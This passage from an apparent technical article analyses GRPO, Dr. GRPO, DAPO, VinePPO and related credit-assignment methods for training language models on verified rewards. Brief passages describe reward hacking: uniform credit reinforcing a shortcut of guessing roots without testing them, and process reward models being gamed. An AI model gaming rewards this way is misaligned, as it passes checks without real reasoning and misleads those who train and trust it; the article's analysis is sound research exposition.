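| 75% | 12.0 | 1.00 | 8% |

A model that improves from 25% to 75% correct earns three times as many rewards under the usual rule, but only 1% more under the interval-like one. It would still learn under the interval-like rule, because the policy-gradient rule compares attempts with each other and a wrong answer never earns the reward. But as the model improved, ΔP for a correct answer would fall from 0.70 to 0.08, whereas it is always 1 under the usual rule with a faultless checker. The average update would weaken as ΔP fell.

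This version reproduces the flat payoff of an interval schedule but not the advantage of pausing, since a model answering a mathematics question has nothing to wait for. She, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Learning to Wait*, noting that a mathematics or coding task is finished when the model stops writing. They studied simulated computing jobs that ran in the background for 35 to 55 seconds on average, where checking too early achieves nothing, much like pressing a lever before a pellet is available. Some of the models learned to time their checks better by reading a summary of the previous round, with no change to their weights. *Learning to Wait* leaves reinforcement learning on such tasks to future work.

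*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney et al., 2026) tested agents on similar tasks, such as watching a simulated website for a new job advertisement. The event happens at a set time, and checking more often can't make it happen sooner. On 40-minute tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed 56% with a tool that paused for a chosen time and 69% with one that waited for the page to meet a condition, at about a tenth of the cost. Training on tasks like these, with a reward for each event the agent caught, would come much closer to an interval schedule than any change to the scoring of mathematics answers.

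No published study appears to have compared ratio-like and interval-like rewards in training a language model. *Chronocooked* (2026) tests whether reinforcement-learning agents can learn fixed intervals, but its agents are small recurrent networks. A fair comparison in language models would need to match the number of rewards, as Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams did with rats. Otherwise, at a success rate of 75%, the model on the usual rule would receive twelve times as many rewards as the other, and any difference between them might come from the amount of reward rather than the schedule.

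## GRPO: how comparison within a group sets the size of the reward

R1-Zero received the same accuracy reward for every correct answer, but GRPO scores each attempt against the others in its group, so how much a reward changed the weights depended on how well the other attempts had done.

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, February 2024) introduced GRPO to train a mathematics model with 7 billion weights. The usual algorithm at the time was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second network to predict how much reward will follow from each point in a response and uses the prediction as the baseline. That network is typically about as large as the model, and it is hard to train when only the last token gets a score. GRPO removes the second network and uses the group's mean reward as the baseline.

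In that first version, the model made 64 attempts at each question, and a reward model scored them. Shao and colleagues had trained the reward model on labels from a rule that checked the answers, so its score estimated correctness. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH (competition problems). By the time of R1-Zero, DeepSeek had replaced the reward model with the answer-checking rule itself and reduced the group to 16 attempts.

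Shao and colleagues also compared GRPO with a simpler method that reinforces all correct attempts equally and ignores the wrong ones. GRPO did better, which they attribute to its varying positive and negative weights. But GRPO also used the reward model's graded scores, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from penalising failures.

### The formula

GRPO gives attempt i the advantage

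A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

where r_i is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of all G rewards in the group. It then adjusts the weights to increase the following quantity, averaged over the attempts in the group:

(1/|y_i|) · Σ_t { min[ρ_t · A_i, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i] − β · KL_t }

Here |y_i| is the number of tokens in attempt i, and the sum runs over those tokens, which all get the same advantage. The ratio ρ_t is token t's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that sampled it. The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range.

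Clipping matters when one batch of attempts is used for several updates, because the model changes after the first. If ε is 0.2, a token in a passing attempt stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by more than 20%, and a token in a failing attempt stops once its probability has fallen by more than 20%. *DeepSeekMath* used each batch for only one update, so every ratio of new to old probability was 1 and clipping had no effect. *DeepSeek-R1* reports an ε of 10 for R1's first stage of reinforcement learning. That lets a token's probability rise to 11 times its old value and sets no lower limit, because a ratio of probabilities can't be negative. According to the same report, a small ε blocks the gradient for many tokens, while a large one can make training unstable.

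The last term penalises the model for moving away from a reference model, usually an earlier copy of itself. KL_t equals π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1, where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the current model and the reference give the token. It is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. The coefficient β was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 for R1-Zero.

### From one pass to sixteen

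With k passes among G attempts and rewards of 1 and 0, the mean is k/G and the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. The advantages become

pass: √((G − k)/k)

fail: −√(k/(G − k))

For a group of 16, this gives:

| Passes | Total reward from the checker | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each fail | Sum of advantages over the passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 | 3.87 |
| 4 | 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 6.93 |
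| 8 | 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 8.00 |
| 12 | 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 6.93 |
| 15 | 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 | 3.87 |
| 16 | 16 | 0 | none | 0 |

In the last row the standard deviation is zero. Programs usually add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero, and the advantages are then zero.

When k of the G attempts in a group pass, the total reward is proportional to k, but the update gives the passing attempts a total positive weight of √(k(G − k)). This weight peaks when half the attempts pass and falls to zero when all of them do. In a group of 16, a model that improves from 4 passes to 12 receives three times as much reward, but the total weight on its passing attempts stays the same. If only one attempt passes, it gets 15 times as much weight as each passing attempt would if 15 passed, whether it came from careful reasoning or a lucky guess.

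The size of the checker's reward does not affect the advantages. If every pass earned 10 instead of 1, each reward's distance from the mean and the standard deviation would both grow tenfold, and the advantages would stay the same. Scoring a failure as −1 instead of 0 also leaves them unchanged.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, extend this to the whole update for a problem, leaving aside clipping and the KL term. Let s̄₊ be the average gradient of the passing attempts, meaning the direction that makes them more likely, and s̄₋ the average gradient of the failing ones. The passes contribute √(k(G − k)) · s̄₊ in total, and the fails contribute the same number times −s̄₋. Dividing by G gives

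update = σ · (s̄₊ − s̄₋), with σ = √(k(G − k))/G

GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, σ, but the update is still proportional to σ. In a group of 16 answers, σ is 0.5 when 8 pass and 0.24 when 1 or 15 pass. Without the division, the update would be proportional to σ², which is 0.25 and 0.06 in those cases.

Bay and Yearick describe σ as the size of the update, which is exact in their simplest case, where a single weight controls the success rate. In a real network, the update's size also depends on the length of s̄₊ − s̄₋. When only one attempt passes, s̄₊ is that attempt's gradient, including its accidental features. If the gradients of all attempts were equally long and at right angles, every mixed group would produce an update of the same length, because the squared advantages always add up to G. It therefore seems safer to read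 σ as the strength of the part of the update that reflects a consistent difference between right and wrong attempts.

### How close this comes to contingency

Subtracting the group's mean amounts to comparing an attempt with the other attempts. If b_i is the average reward of the other G − 1 attempts, the group's total reward is r_i + (G − 1) · b_i, and it follows that

r_i − mean = ((G − 1)/G) · (r_i − b_i)

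In a group of 16 attempts with 4 passes, a passing attempt is 0.75 above the group mean. The mean of the other 15 attempts, b_i, is 3/15 = 0.2, so the passing attempt is 0.8 above b_i, and 15/16 of 0.8 is 0.75. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) uses b_i directly. The two forms of centring are interchangeable because a small change in the learning rate makes up for the constant factor of 15/16.

The expression r_i − b_i resembles the contingency, ΔP, but r_i is a single result, and the other attempts may have used the same method as this one. ΔP is exactly the difference in average advantage, before division by the group's standard deviation, between attempts that share a feature and attempts that lack it. Suppose 8 of 16 attempts test their solutions for spurious roots and 6 of these pass, while 2 of the other 8 pass. The group's mean reward is 0.5, so the average advantage is 0.25 for attempts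 with a test and −0.25 for those without. The difference of 0.5 is ΔP as measured in this group. This equality holds for any feature, however many attempts share it, as long as some have it and some don't.

Dividing by σ changes the gap to ΔP/σ, so the same contingency has more effect on some problems than on others. If 5 of 8 attempts pass with a test and 3 of 8 pass without one, ΔP is 0.25, σ is 0.5 and the gap is 0.50. If 2 of 8 pass with a test and none pass without one, ΔP is still 0.25, but σ is 0.33 and the gap is 0.76, so testing gets about 50% more credit on the harder problem.

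GRPO's push on a feature equals the correlation between the feature and passing, multiplied by the spread of the feature across the group. This resembles the key quantity in Perez and Dickinson's model of the rat, which is a correlation between pressing and pellets, but their model compares stretches of time, while GRPO compares attempts at one problem.

Comparison within a group can also fail to reveal that reward depends on a behavior. If all 16 attempts test their solutions, the group has no attempt without testing for comparison, so testing itself gets no credit, even if the model would have failed without it.

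GRPO is still sensitive to the kind of schedule. Under the interval-like rule of one reward per group, a group with 12 correct attempts would be scored as if it had only one. The rewarded attempt would get an advantage of +3.87, and the other 11 correct ones would get −0.26 each, the same as the wrong ones. The advantages of the correct attempts would sum to 1.03, compared with 6.93 under the usual rule.

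*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) analyses rewards that depend on other attempts in the group. If a group has two attempts and both earn a bonus for differing from each other, the bonus raises both rewards equally. Subtracting the group's mean reward then removes the bonus, so GRPO can't learn from it. With 16 attempts, GRPO keeps 47% of the true gradient for a bonus shared by pairs. An ordinary verified reward avoids the problem because it depends only on the attempt's own answer.

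### Which problems count for more

In a large group, the mean reward approaches the success rate p, and the standard deviation approaches √(p(1 − p)). Without the division, the average update for a problem is the gradient of p. With it, the update is that gradient multiplied by

1/√(p(1 − p))

This weight is 2 for a problem the model solves half the time, 4.6 at a success rate of 5% or 95%, and 10 at 1% or 99%. It is the derivative of 2·arcsin(√p), so GRPO maximises the average of 2·arcsin(√p) across problems instead of the average success rate. Bay and Yearick credit this result to Christos Thrampoulidis and colleagues. Raising a problem from 1% to 5% adds 0.25 to this objective, while raising one from 50% to 54% adds 0.08.

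Evenly split groups still produce the strongest update, because the weight applies to the gradient of p, which tends to be small when p is close to 0 or 1. If a single parameter sets the log-odds of success, that gradient is p(1 − p), so the update is p(1 − p) without the division and √(p(1 − p)) with it. A problem with a 50% success rate then gets 5.3 times the update of one with a 5% rate without the division, and 2.3 times with it.

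Bay and Yearick estimated the effect of the division on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with success rates measured over 64 attempts by Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The division raises the share of the total update that goes to problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% from 13.9% to 24.7%, and lowers the share for problems between 40% and 60% from 22.8% to 17.5%. These estimates assume large groups and the single-weight formula.

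Small groups weaken the effect because, when the success rate is very low or very high, their attempts are often all wrong or all correct, and such groups contribute nothing. At a success rate of 5%, a group of 8 attempts produces on average 54% of the update that a large group would, and reaching 95% of that update takes a group of 69. At a success rate of 50%, a group of 11 is enough to reach 95%.

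In a simulation of 6,000 problems with groups of 8, the share for extreme problems rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%. The hardest quarter of the problems still reached an average success rate of 99% with division by σ and 88% without it. Each simulated problem had its own weight, so learning on one could not help with another, although it might in a language model. Because σ is never more than 0.5, dividing by it also at least doubles every advantage. Unless the learning rates compensated for this, some of the difference may reflect larger steps.

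### The case against both divisions

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that GRPO should not divide by the standard deviation or by the length of the attempt. They call both divisions biases because neither belongs in the gradient of the expected reward, which training aims to maximise. Their version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), removes both. It also drops the KL term because, they argue, a rule-based checker, unlike a reward model, doesn't become less reliable as the policy changes.

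The division by length affects right and wrong answers differently. In a group with 4 passes, each failing attempt has an advantage of −0.58. In an attempt of 1,000 tokens, each token gets −0.00058, and in one of 10,000, each gets a tenth of that. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, while among correct answers it reinforces the short ones more per token. Liu and colleagues found the same division in all five open-source implementations of PPO they examined, although PPO's formula doesn't contain it.

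Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, was trained on MATH questions with GRPO and, separately, with Dr. GRPO. Responses grew longer under both as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the gains in reward had slowed, whereas Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, wrong answers were much shorter with Dr. GRPO than with GRPO, and accuracy did not suffer. A version of Llama-3.2-3B with extra training on mathematical text showed a similar difference in length.

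Training works without either division. With Dr. GRPO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 16.7% to 43.3% on the 2024 AIME after 27 hours on eight GPUs. But the comparisons removed both divisions at once. The results on length are what we would expect from removing the division by length, and they provide little evidence about whether weighting problems by difficulty does any harm. It is easy to change one division without the other. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) uses a version of GRPO that keeps the division by the standard deviation but divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so that every token counts equally.

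Liu and colleagues also suggest that the length bias may help explain why R1-Zero's responses grew so long, which many people took as a sign of better reasoning. Their measurements give this only weak support. On 500 MATH questions, the average correct response grew from 621 characters for the base model to 4,965 for R1-Zero, and the average incorrect response from 1,039 to 8,206. Both grew about eightfold, but a bias towards long wrong answers should have made incorrect responses grow by a larger factor. The figures don't rule the bias out, because they leave out responses that hit the length limit and the two models failed on different questions. It is also uncertain whether R1-Zero's training divided by length. The objective printed in *DeepSeek-R1* uses one ratio for the whole attempt and has no such division, though the paper's remark about clipping individual tokens suggests that the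 code may have differed.

Whether dividing by the standard deviation counts as a bias depends on the goal. With or without the division, the objective is highest when the model solves every problem every time, but the division changes which problems are favoured during training. Someone who mainly wants progress on hard problems might prefer GRPO's weights, although these favour nearly solved problems just as much. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Variance*, leave out the division, citing earlier work as showing that it doesn't improve performance.

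### Better baselines

With only a few attempts per problem, the group's mean is a poor estimate of the success rate. Zeng and colleagues improve it by borrowing information from the other problems in the batch. Their baseline is

b = (1 − λ) · (mean of the other attempts at this problem) + λ · (mean over the other problems)

This is called a *shrinkage* estimate because it pulls each problem's mean towards the overall mean. The best value of λ is close to v/(v + s), where v is the average error variance of a problem's own mean and s is the variance of the true success rates across problems.

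Suppose the success rates average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3. Then s is 0.09, and the average of p(1 − p) is 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. With 4 attempts per problem, each mean comes from the other 3, so v is 0.16/3 = 0.053 and λ is about 0.37. With 16 attempts, λ falls to about 0.1. If all 4 attempts at a problem fail, the baseline is 0.37 × 0.5, or about 0.19, and each failure gets an advantage of −0.19, whereas GRPO would give zero. The average update remains unbiased because each attempt's baseline excludes its own reward.

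Compared with the leave-one-out baseline, shrinkage reduced the variance of the gradient by between 11% and 67% in four training runs. The gains in accuracy were smaller. Zeng and colleagues trained a model with half a billion weights on GSM8K, using several baselines and five random seeds for each:

| Attempts per problem | Shrinkage | Best other baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55.2% | 54.8% |
| 4 | 57.3% | 56.5% |
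| 8 | 58.9% | 58.3% |

The advantage is consistent, but always less than one percentage point.

*Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Sheng and Zheng, 2025) revisits the variance-minimising baseline that had brought only a slight gain in the simulations Williams cited. Apart from an adjustment for the KL term, this baseline is the average reward, with each attempt weighted by the squared length of its gradient. If a quarter of the attempts pass and the squared length is twice as large for failures, the baseline is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.75 × 2) = 0.14 instead of 0.25. Huang and colleagues report that it gave less noisy updates and better accuracy than standard baselines when they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics. The benefit may depend on how much the gradients vary in length.

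### Predicting the course of training

Other researchers have tried to predict how the success rate changes over a whole run. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that under mild assumptions, GRPO with a KL term brings the success rate to a fixed point above that of the reference model. Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, start from this result and treat the approach to the fixed point as the motion of a damped spring:

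M · e″ + C · e′ + K · e = noise

Here e is the distance between the current average reward and its final level, and e′ and e″ are its rate of change and acceleration. M is the inertia, which comes from the optimiser's momentum. C is the damping, which falls when the attempts come from an outdated copy of the model, and K is the strength of the pull towards the fixed point. Group size G affects only the noise, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√G. The equation therefore predicts the same average reward curve for groups of 4 and 16, with a slow start, a fast middle and a plateau.

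Ghosh and colleagues trained three models with between 1.5 and 7 billion weights on GSM8K, using both group sizes and two random seeds. The predicted curve fitted the training reward well, with an R² of at least 0.91, and the plateau was about the same for both group sizes. This is weaker evidence for the theory than the R² suggests, because they estimated the curve's start, plateau and speed from the same data, and many S-shaped curves would fit about as well. On held-out questions, the fit for groups of 4 was often poor, with an R² of around 0.55 to 0.69, which they attribute to sparse measurements. But for two of the three models, the held-out reward also lagged behind the training reward when groups were small, which the theory does not explain.

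The claim that group size doesn't affect the average curve can only be approximately true. By Bay and Yearick's formula, at a success rate of 50%, a group of 4 gives 81% of the large-group update and a group of 16 gives 97%. At a success rate of 5%, these figures fall to 37% and 71%. On problems that the model rarely solves, it should therefore learn about half as fast per step with groups of 4 as with groups of 16. A test on grade-school problems would be unlikely to show this difference.

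## One reward for thousands of tokens: experiments on crediting single steps

GRPO compares whole attempts with each other and gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. Suppose an attempt at the square-root equation uses 2,000 tokens on a substitution that leads nowhere, then starts again and finds the right expression. Training reinforces the false start as much as the solution. In a failed attempt, it discourages the correct steps as much as the mistake.

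### Two tokens, one reward

Suppose a response has only two tokens. The first is A or B, the second is C or D, and the model picks each with probability 0.5. An attempt passes if it starts with A, whatever comes second. With the success rate of 0.5 as the baseline, a pass has an advantage of +0.5 and a failure −0.5. One weight sets the log-odds of A over B, and another sets the log-odds of C over D. The gradient for each weight is +0.5 when the model picks the first option and −0.5 when it picks the second. Multiplying advantage by gradient gives:

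| Attempt | Advantage | Push towards A | Push towards C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | +0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| A, D | +0.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| B, C | −0.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| B, D | −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Average | 0 | +0.25 | 0 |

The average push on the second token is correctly zero, because ΔP for C is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. But in any single attempt, the second token gets a push as large as the first token's, in a random direction.

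Averaging over 16 attempts reduces the random push to a standard deviation of 0.06, a quarter of the useful push. That is tolerable for one irrelevant token, but with 1,000 irrelevant tokens, each with its own weight, the random pushes combine to a length of about 2, eight times the useful push. Making the two equal would take 1,000 attempts. This is only a rough guide to real models, which share weights between tokens and give most of the tokens they write a probability close to 1. Still, it shows how a link between a token and the reward can hold on average but be lost in the noise of a single update.

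### When the average is misleading

Training does not directly favour a useless step just because it appears in good attempts. Suppose half of all attempts begin well and pass 90% of the time, while the other half begin badly and pass 10% of the time. The model restates the question in half of the attempts that begin well and in none that begin badly, and restating does not affect the result. Attempts with a restatement then pass 90% of the time, and attempts without one pass 37% of the time. Yet the average push on restating is zero, because after a good beginning the attempts that skip it pass just as often and push the other way. Restating still becomes more common, but only because good beginnings do. The gap in average advantage between attempts with and without a feature can therefore exaggerate how much training favours the feature itself.

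The average is more seriously wrong when a flawed step raises the chance of passing. For a = 3, squaring the equation twice gives four candidate roots, 1, −2 and two irrational numbers, and only 1 solves the original equation. A model that keeps the positive whole number without testing it will pass. If the model often makes mistakes when testing roots, guessing passes more often than testing, and training favours guessing on average. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) warn in *VeriGate* that uniform credit can reinforce such shortcuts, which keep accuracy up without improving the reasoning. Neither more attempts nor crediting each step by its effect on the final answer would help, because guessing does improve the chance of passing.

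### Restarting from each step

Researchers can return to any point in a language model's attempt and see how else it might have continued by feeding the question and the response up to that point back into the model. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) used this to measure how each step changes the chance of success.

They divide an attempt into steps, such as a clause or a line of algebra. At each boundary, the model writes nine new continuations, and the share that pass is an estimate of the chance of success from that point, V. The advantage of a step is

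A = V(after the step) − V(before the step)

and every token in the step gets this advantage. The continuations serve only as measurements, so training does not reinforce them. Over a whole attempt, the step advantages add up to the reward minus the success rate at the start. VinePPO therefore divides among the steps an amount that uniform credit gives in full to every token.

This advantage, A, is closely related to contingency, ΔP, which is the probability of a correct answer if the model takes the step minus the probability if it doesn't, from the same starting point. If the model takes the step with probability q, then A = (1 − q) · ΔP. A step that the model almost always takes therefore gets almost no credit, even if the solution depends on it.

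In one example, the model has to find the vertex of a parabola. The two steps in which it completes the square get +0.2 and +0.5, and the other six get zero. In another, the model needs the x for which f(x) = 4 but tries to find f(4), and this step gets −0.6. In a third, the model adds two fractions correctly, but one harmless line gets −0.3 and the next gets +0.4. Noise could explain much of this, since each estimate comes from nine continuations and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of up to 0.24.

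Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models with 1.1 and 7 billion weights on GSM8K and MATH, using 64 attempts per question for every method. VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO in all four combinations of model and dataset. The comparison with PPO is the most controlled, because the two runs differed only in how they estimated V. On MATH, a training step took VinePPO 380 seconds and PPO 80 for the smaller model, and 583 and 312 for the larger one. But VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in about a ninth of the steps for the smaller model and just over a third for the larger one, which cut the total time by factors of 3.0 and 1.5.

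PPO is supposed to credit single steps too, through its second network. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested whether that network could pick the best of five possible next steps, and for most of training it did little better than chance. This may explain why GRPO could drop the network without losing much. Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that most steps hardly changed the chance of success, so uniform credit in these responses goes mostly to steps like the second token in the example.

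### Restarting where the outcome is open

Responses in these experiments had at most 1,024 tokens. For an attempt of 10,000 tokens with 100 steps, VinePPO would need 900 continuations averaging about 5,000 tokens, or 4.5 million tokens to credit one attempt. *Variance-Optimal State Resampling for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) presents VSR, a method that uses restarts with less computation. VSR searches past attempts for points from which the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, and trains on new continuations from those points. It does not measure individual steps.

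If p is the chance of success from a point s, the spread of the rewards there is σ(s) = √(p(1 − p)). Wang, Liu and Wang prove that the updates are least noisy when training starts from each point with probability proportional to

d(s) · σ(s)

where d(s) is how often the model reaches the point. The proof assumes that the typical size of the gradient is the same at every point and unrelated to the reward. Take three points that the model reaches equally often, with success rates of 2%, 50% and 98%. The rule gives the middle one 64% of the restarts and the others 18% each. A group of eight continuations has a 99% chance of containing both passes and failures at the middle point, but only 15% at either of the others.

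Since neither d nor σ is known, VSR approximates both. Each training step works as follows:

1. The model makes eight attempts at each new question and eight continuations from each stored point. In the mathematics runs, half of each batch came from stored points.
2. GRPO computes the advantages within each group as usual. Tokens before the restart point are fixed and get no update.
3. VSR stores the intermediate points of new attempts that passed, and discards old ones so that the store reflects what the model currently does.
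4. It estimates the chance of success at a stored point as p̂ = (1 − α) · p₀ + α, where p₀ is the success rate from the question and α is how far through the attempt the point lies. It then picks points in proportion to √(p̂(1 − p̂)).

The estimate does not depend on the text's content. If one in eight attempts starting from the question passes, VSR favours points about 43% of the way through, whether or not anything was decided there. In a check on 150 points from MATH problems, the score correlated with the measured spread at 0.44.

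For mathematics, Wang, Liu and Wang chose 1,000 problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved at most once in 32 attempts. The model had so few successes that they first filled the store with partial solutions by DeepSeek-R1. VSR barely improved the model's average accuracy on six benchmarks, which was 37.2% before training, 37.6% after VSR and 36.1% after GRPO. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained more, rising from 15.7% to 19.1% with VSR, compared with 15.4% after GRPO. Restarting at random from a fixed set of DeepSeek-R1's partial solutions gave 17.1%, so a good part of the gain came from the stronger model's help. Each result comes from a single run.

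The results on BabyAI, where an agent follows instructions in a small simulated world, are more convincing because the model used only its own past attempts. A model with 1.5 billion weights completed 30.4% of tasks after training with GiGPO, a relative of GRPO for tasks with many steps, and 47.6% with VSR added. VSR also cut the number of tokens generated over the same number of updates by more than half. But restarting from stored points picked at random did nearly as well, averaging 44.0% over three runs against 48.2% for the full method. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from restarting itself rather than from how the points are chosen.

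Restarts also reduce the credit problem. All eight continuations share the same beginning, so any difference in their rewards comes from what follows it, and each reward applies to fewer tokens. However, every token within a continuation still gets the same credit.

Wang, Liu and Wang also restarted failed attempts from three cut points. The new continuations passed 40% of the time from the earliest point, 26% from the middle one and 13% from the last. Many failed attempts had therefore begun well enough to succeed, but uniform credit would have penalized their early steps as much as their mistakes.

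### Scoring steps with a second model

A *process reward model* is a network trained to score individual reasoning steps. Shao and colleagues tried one in *DeepSeekMath*, alongside the version of GRPO that scores whole attempts. They standardised the step scores across the group and gave each token the sum of the scores for its own step and all later ones. This worked better than one score per attempt. But the network's scores can be wrong, which again brings the risk of reward hacking.

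Agrawal and colleagues limit this risk by using step scores only when every attempt in a group fails. If some attempts pass and others fail, the update is ordinary GRPO. In an all-fail group, each step gets the sum of its own score and those of later steps, standardised across the group.

Summing the step scores before standardising them causes a problem that *DeepSeekMath* avoided. Suppose every attempt has four steps and every step scores 0.5. The sums from each step onward are 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5, so the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training then reinforces early steps and discourages late ones, although all the scores are the same. Standardising before summing would give every step an advantage of zero.

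VeriGate raised accuracy by an average of 20% for a model with 1.5 billion weights and 12% for one with 7 billion, but these are averages of relative gains. On the 2024 AIME, the larger model's rise from 6.7% to 10%, which is one more problem out of 30, counts as a gain of 50%. In percentage points, the average gains are 3.0 and 1.6. For the smaller model, the six benchmarks average out as follows:

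| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO, answer check only | 24.8% |
| One combined step score per attempt, always | 10.0% |
| One combined step score per attempt, only in all-fail groups | 26.7% |
| Separate step scores, always | 21.7% |
| Separate step scores, only in all-fail groups (VeriGate) | 27.8% |

Results were much worse when the judge's scores replaced the answer check. VeriGate gained 3.0 points, but 1.9 of those remained when each attempt in an all-fail group got a single score, so crediting separate steps added only about one point. Dr. GRPO, which uses no step scores, reached 26.6%. These results support learning from all-fail groups more strongly than step-level credit.

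### Training on the uncertain tokens

It may be possible to reduce the noise without measuring or judging any steps. The *entropy* of a token position measures how uncertain the model is about what to write there:

H = −Σ p · log p

where the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. It is zero if the model is certain and 0.69 if it is choosing evenly between two tokens. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured it for over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote on AIME problems. At about half the positions, entropy was below 0.01, and only 20% exceeded 0.67. The most uncertain positions often held words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose", where the reasoning can change direction. The least uncertain held word endings and pieces of formulas.

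They then trained three models with DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, and updated only the most uncertain 20% of tokens. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was:

| Model | All tokens | Most uncertain 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% |

Training the 8B model on only the other 80% of tokens gave much worse results.

The policy-gradient rule predicts something like this. The average push on a choice is q(1 − q) · ΔP, so a choice with q = 0.99 gets a twenty-fifth of the average push that an even choice gets with the same ΔP. The random part of the push is proportional to √(q(1 − q)), so it shrinks only to a fifth. Nearly certain tokens therefore contribute more noise relative to signal. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) derives a more general limit on how much credit a low-entropy position can carry.

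Later tests have been less favourable to the 20% rule. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen3-14B, trained with one update per batch, scored 57.5% with the rule and 57.4% with ordinary GRPO. With eight updates per batch, the rule scored 55.9% and ordinary GRPO 51.1%, but GRPO with all tokens and DAPO's looser upper clipping limit scored 56.2%. A shorter response limit may partly explain why the original gain did not reappear. The limit was 8,192 tokens instead of 20,480, and in the original experiment the rule had lengthened the 14B model's AIME responses to about 12,000 tokens.

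High entropy is also an imperfect sign of an important decision. Huang, Xu and colleagues found that the most uncertain 1% of tokens were often formatting or common terms such as "sqrt", while words like "wait" and "perhaps" were more typical of the tokens with the lowest probability. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) cites a warning that most high-entropy tokens are unrelated to planning. But giving low-probability tokens too much weight can make training unstable, as *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) notes.

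Comparisons of models before and after training also find that the changes are concentrated in a minority of token positions. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), the most uncertain 10% of 2,048 positions accounted for 70% of the change. This alone does not show that those positions matter, because uncertain choices change more easily. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, has better evidence. The team compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained on verified rewards and found almost no change at more than 83% of positions in one and 98% in the other. Replacing a small fraction of the original model's tokens with the trained model's choices as it wrote progressively recovered the gains from training. The reverse substitution, with a similarly small number of tokens, returned accuracy to the original level. In the DAPO-trained version, the changed positions included some where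 the original model had been confident, so a rule that skips all low-entropy tokens would miss them.

### Token, step or attempt

For newly sampled attempts, a uniform-credit update is the same whether each token or the whole attempt is treated as one choice, because the log-probability of an attempt is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The distinction matters once a method estimates the chance of success partway through an attempt. *TPPO* (2026) describes current methods that treat the whole attempt as one choice and others that use restarts, step rewards or learned values for each point.

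The choice also changes the comparison with a lever press. A press consists of smaller movements, but the equipment registers only that the lever went down, so the pellet rewards all of them. A whole attempt is like a press in this respect, but it can contain thousands of separate choices, most of which, like the choice between C and D, make little or no difference to the result. Delaying the reward weakens goal-directed control in rats, whereas uniform credit treats the first token of a long attempt the same as the last.

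The step is the most useful unit for measuring contingency, because a restart holds everything before it constant, but it is also the least well defined. Kazemnejad and colleagues split solutions at punctuation and line breaks. In VSR, the response is everything after the restart point, which may be a few lines in one group and most of a solution in another.

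## DAPO: leaving out problems that are always or never solved

A *uniform* group is one in which all attempts pass or all fail, and a *mixed* group has at least one pass and one failure. Uniform groups provide no training signal in GRPO, so DAPO, a variant from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards them and samples more problems until it has enough mixed groups.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, call this step *dynamic sampling*. They had noticed that the share of problems with only correct attempts kept rising during training. Fewer and fewer problems in each batch therefore contributed to the update, which made it noisier. With dynamic sampling, a training step works as follows:

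1. The current model makes 16 attempts at each problem in a set, and the checker marks them.
2. The program discards the uniform groups and stores the mixed ones.
3. If it has stored fewer than 512 groups, it returns to the first step with new problems. The weights stay the same in the meantime.
4. Once it has 512 groups, it computes the advantages with GRPO's formula and divides the 8,192 attempts among 16 updates.

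The filter depends only on whether the answers are correct, although DAPO's reward also includes a length penalty, which grows from 0 at 16,384 tokens to 1 at 20,480. DAPO therefore drops a group of sixteen correct answers even if their different lengths earn them different rewards, whereas plain GRPO would favour the shorter ones.

### The gain on the AIME

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B and measured its average accuracy over 32 attempts at each problem of the 2024 AIME. They report the effect of adding one change after another:

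| Training | Accuracy |
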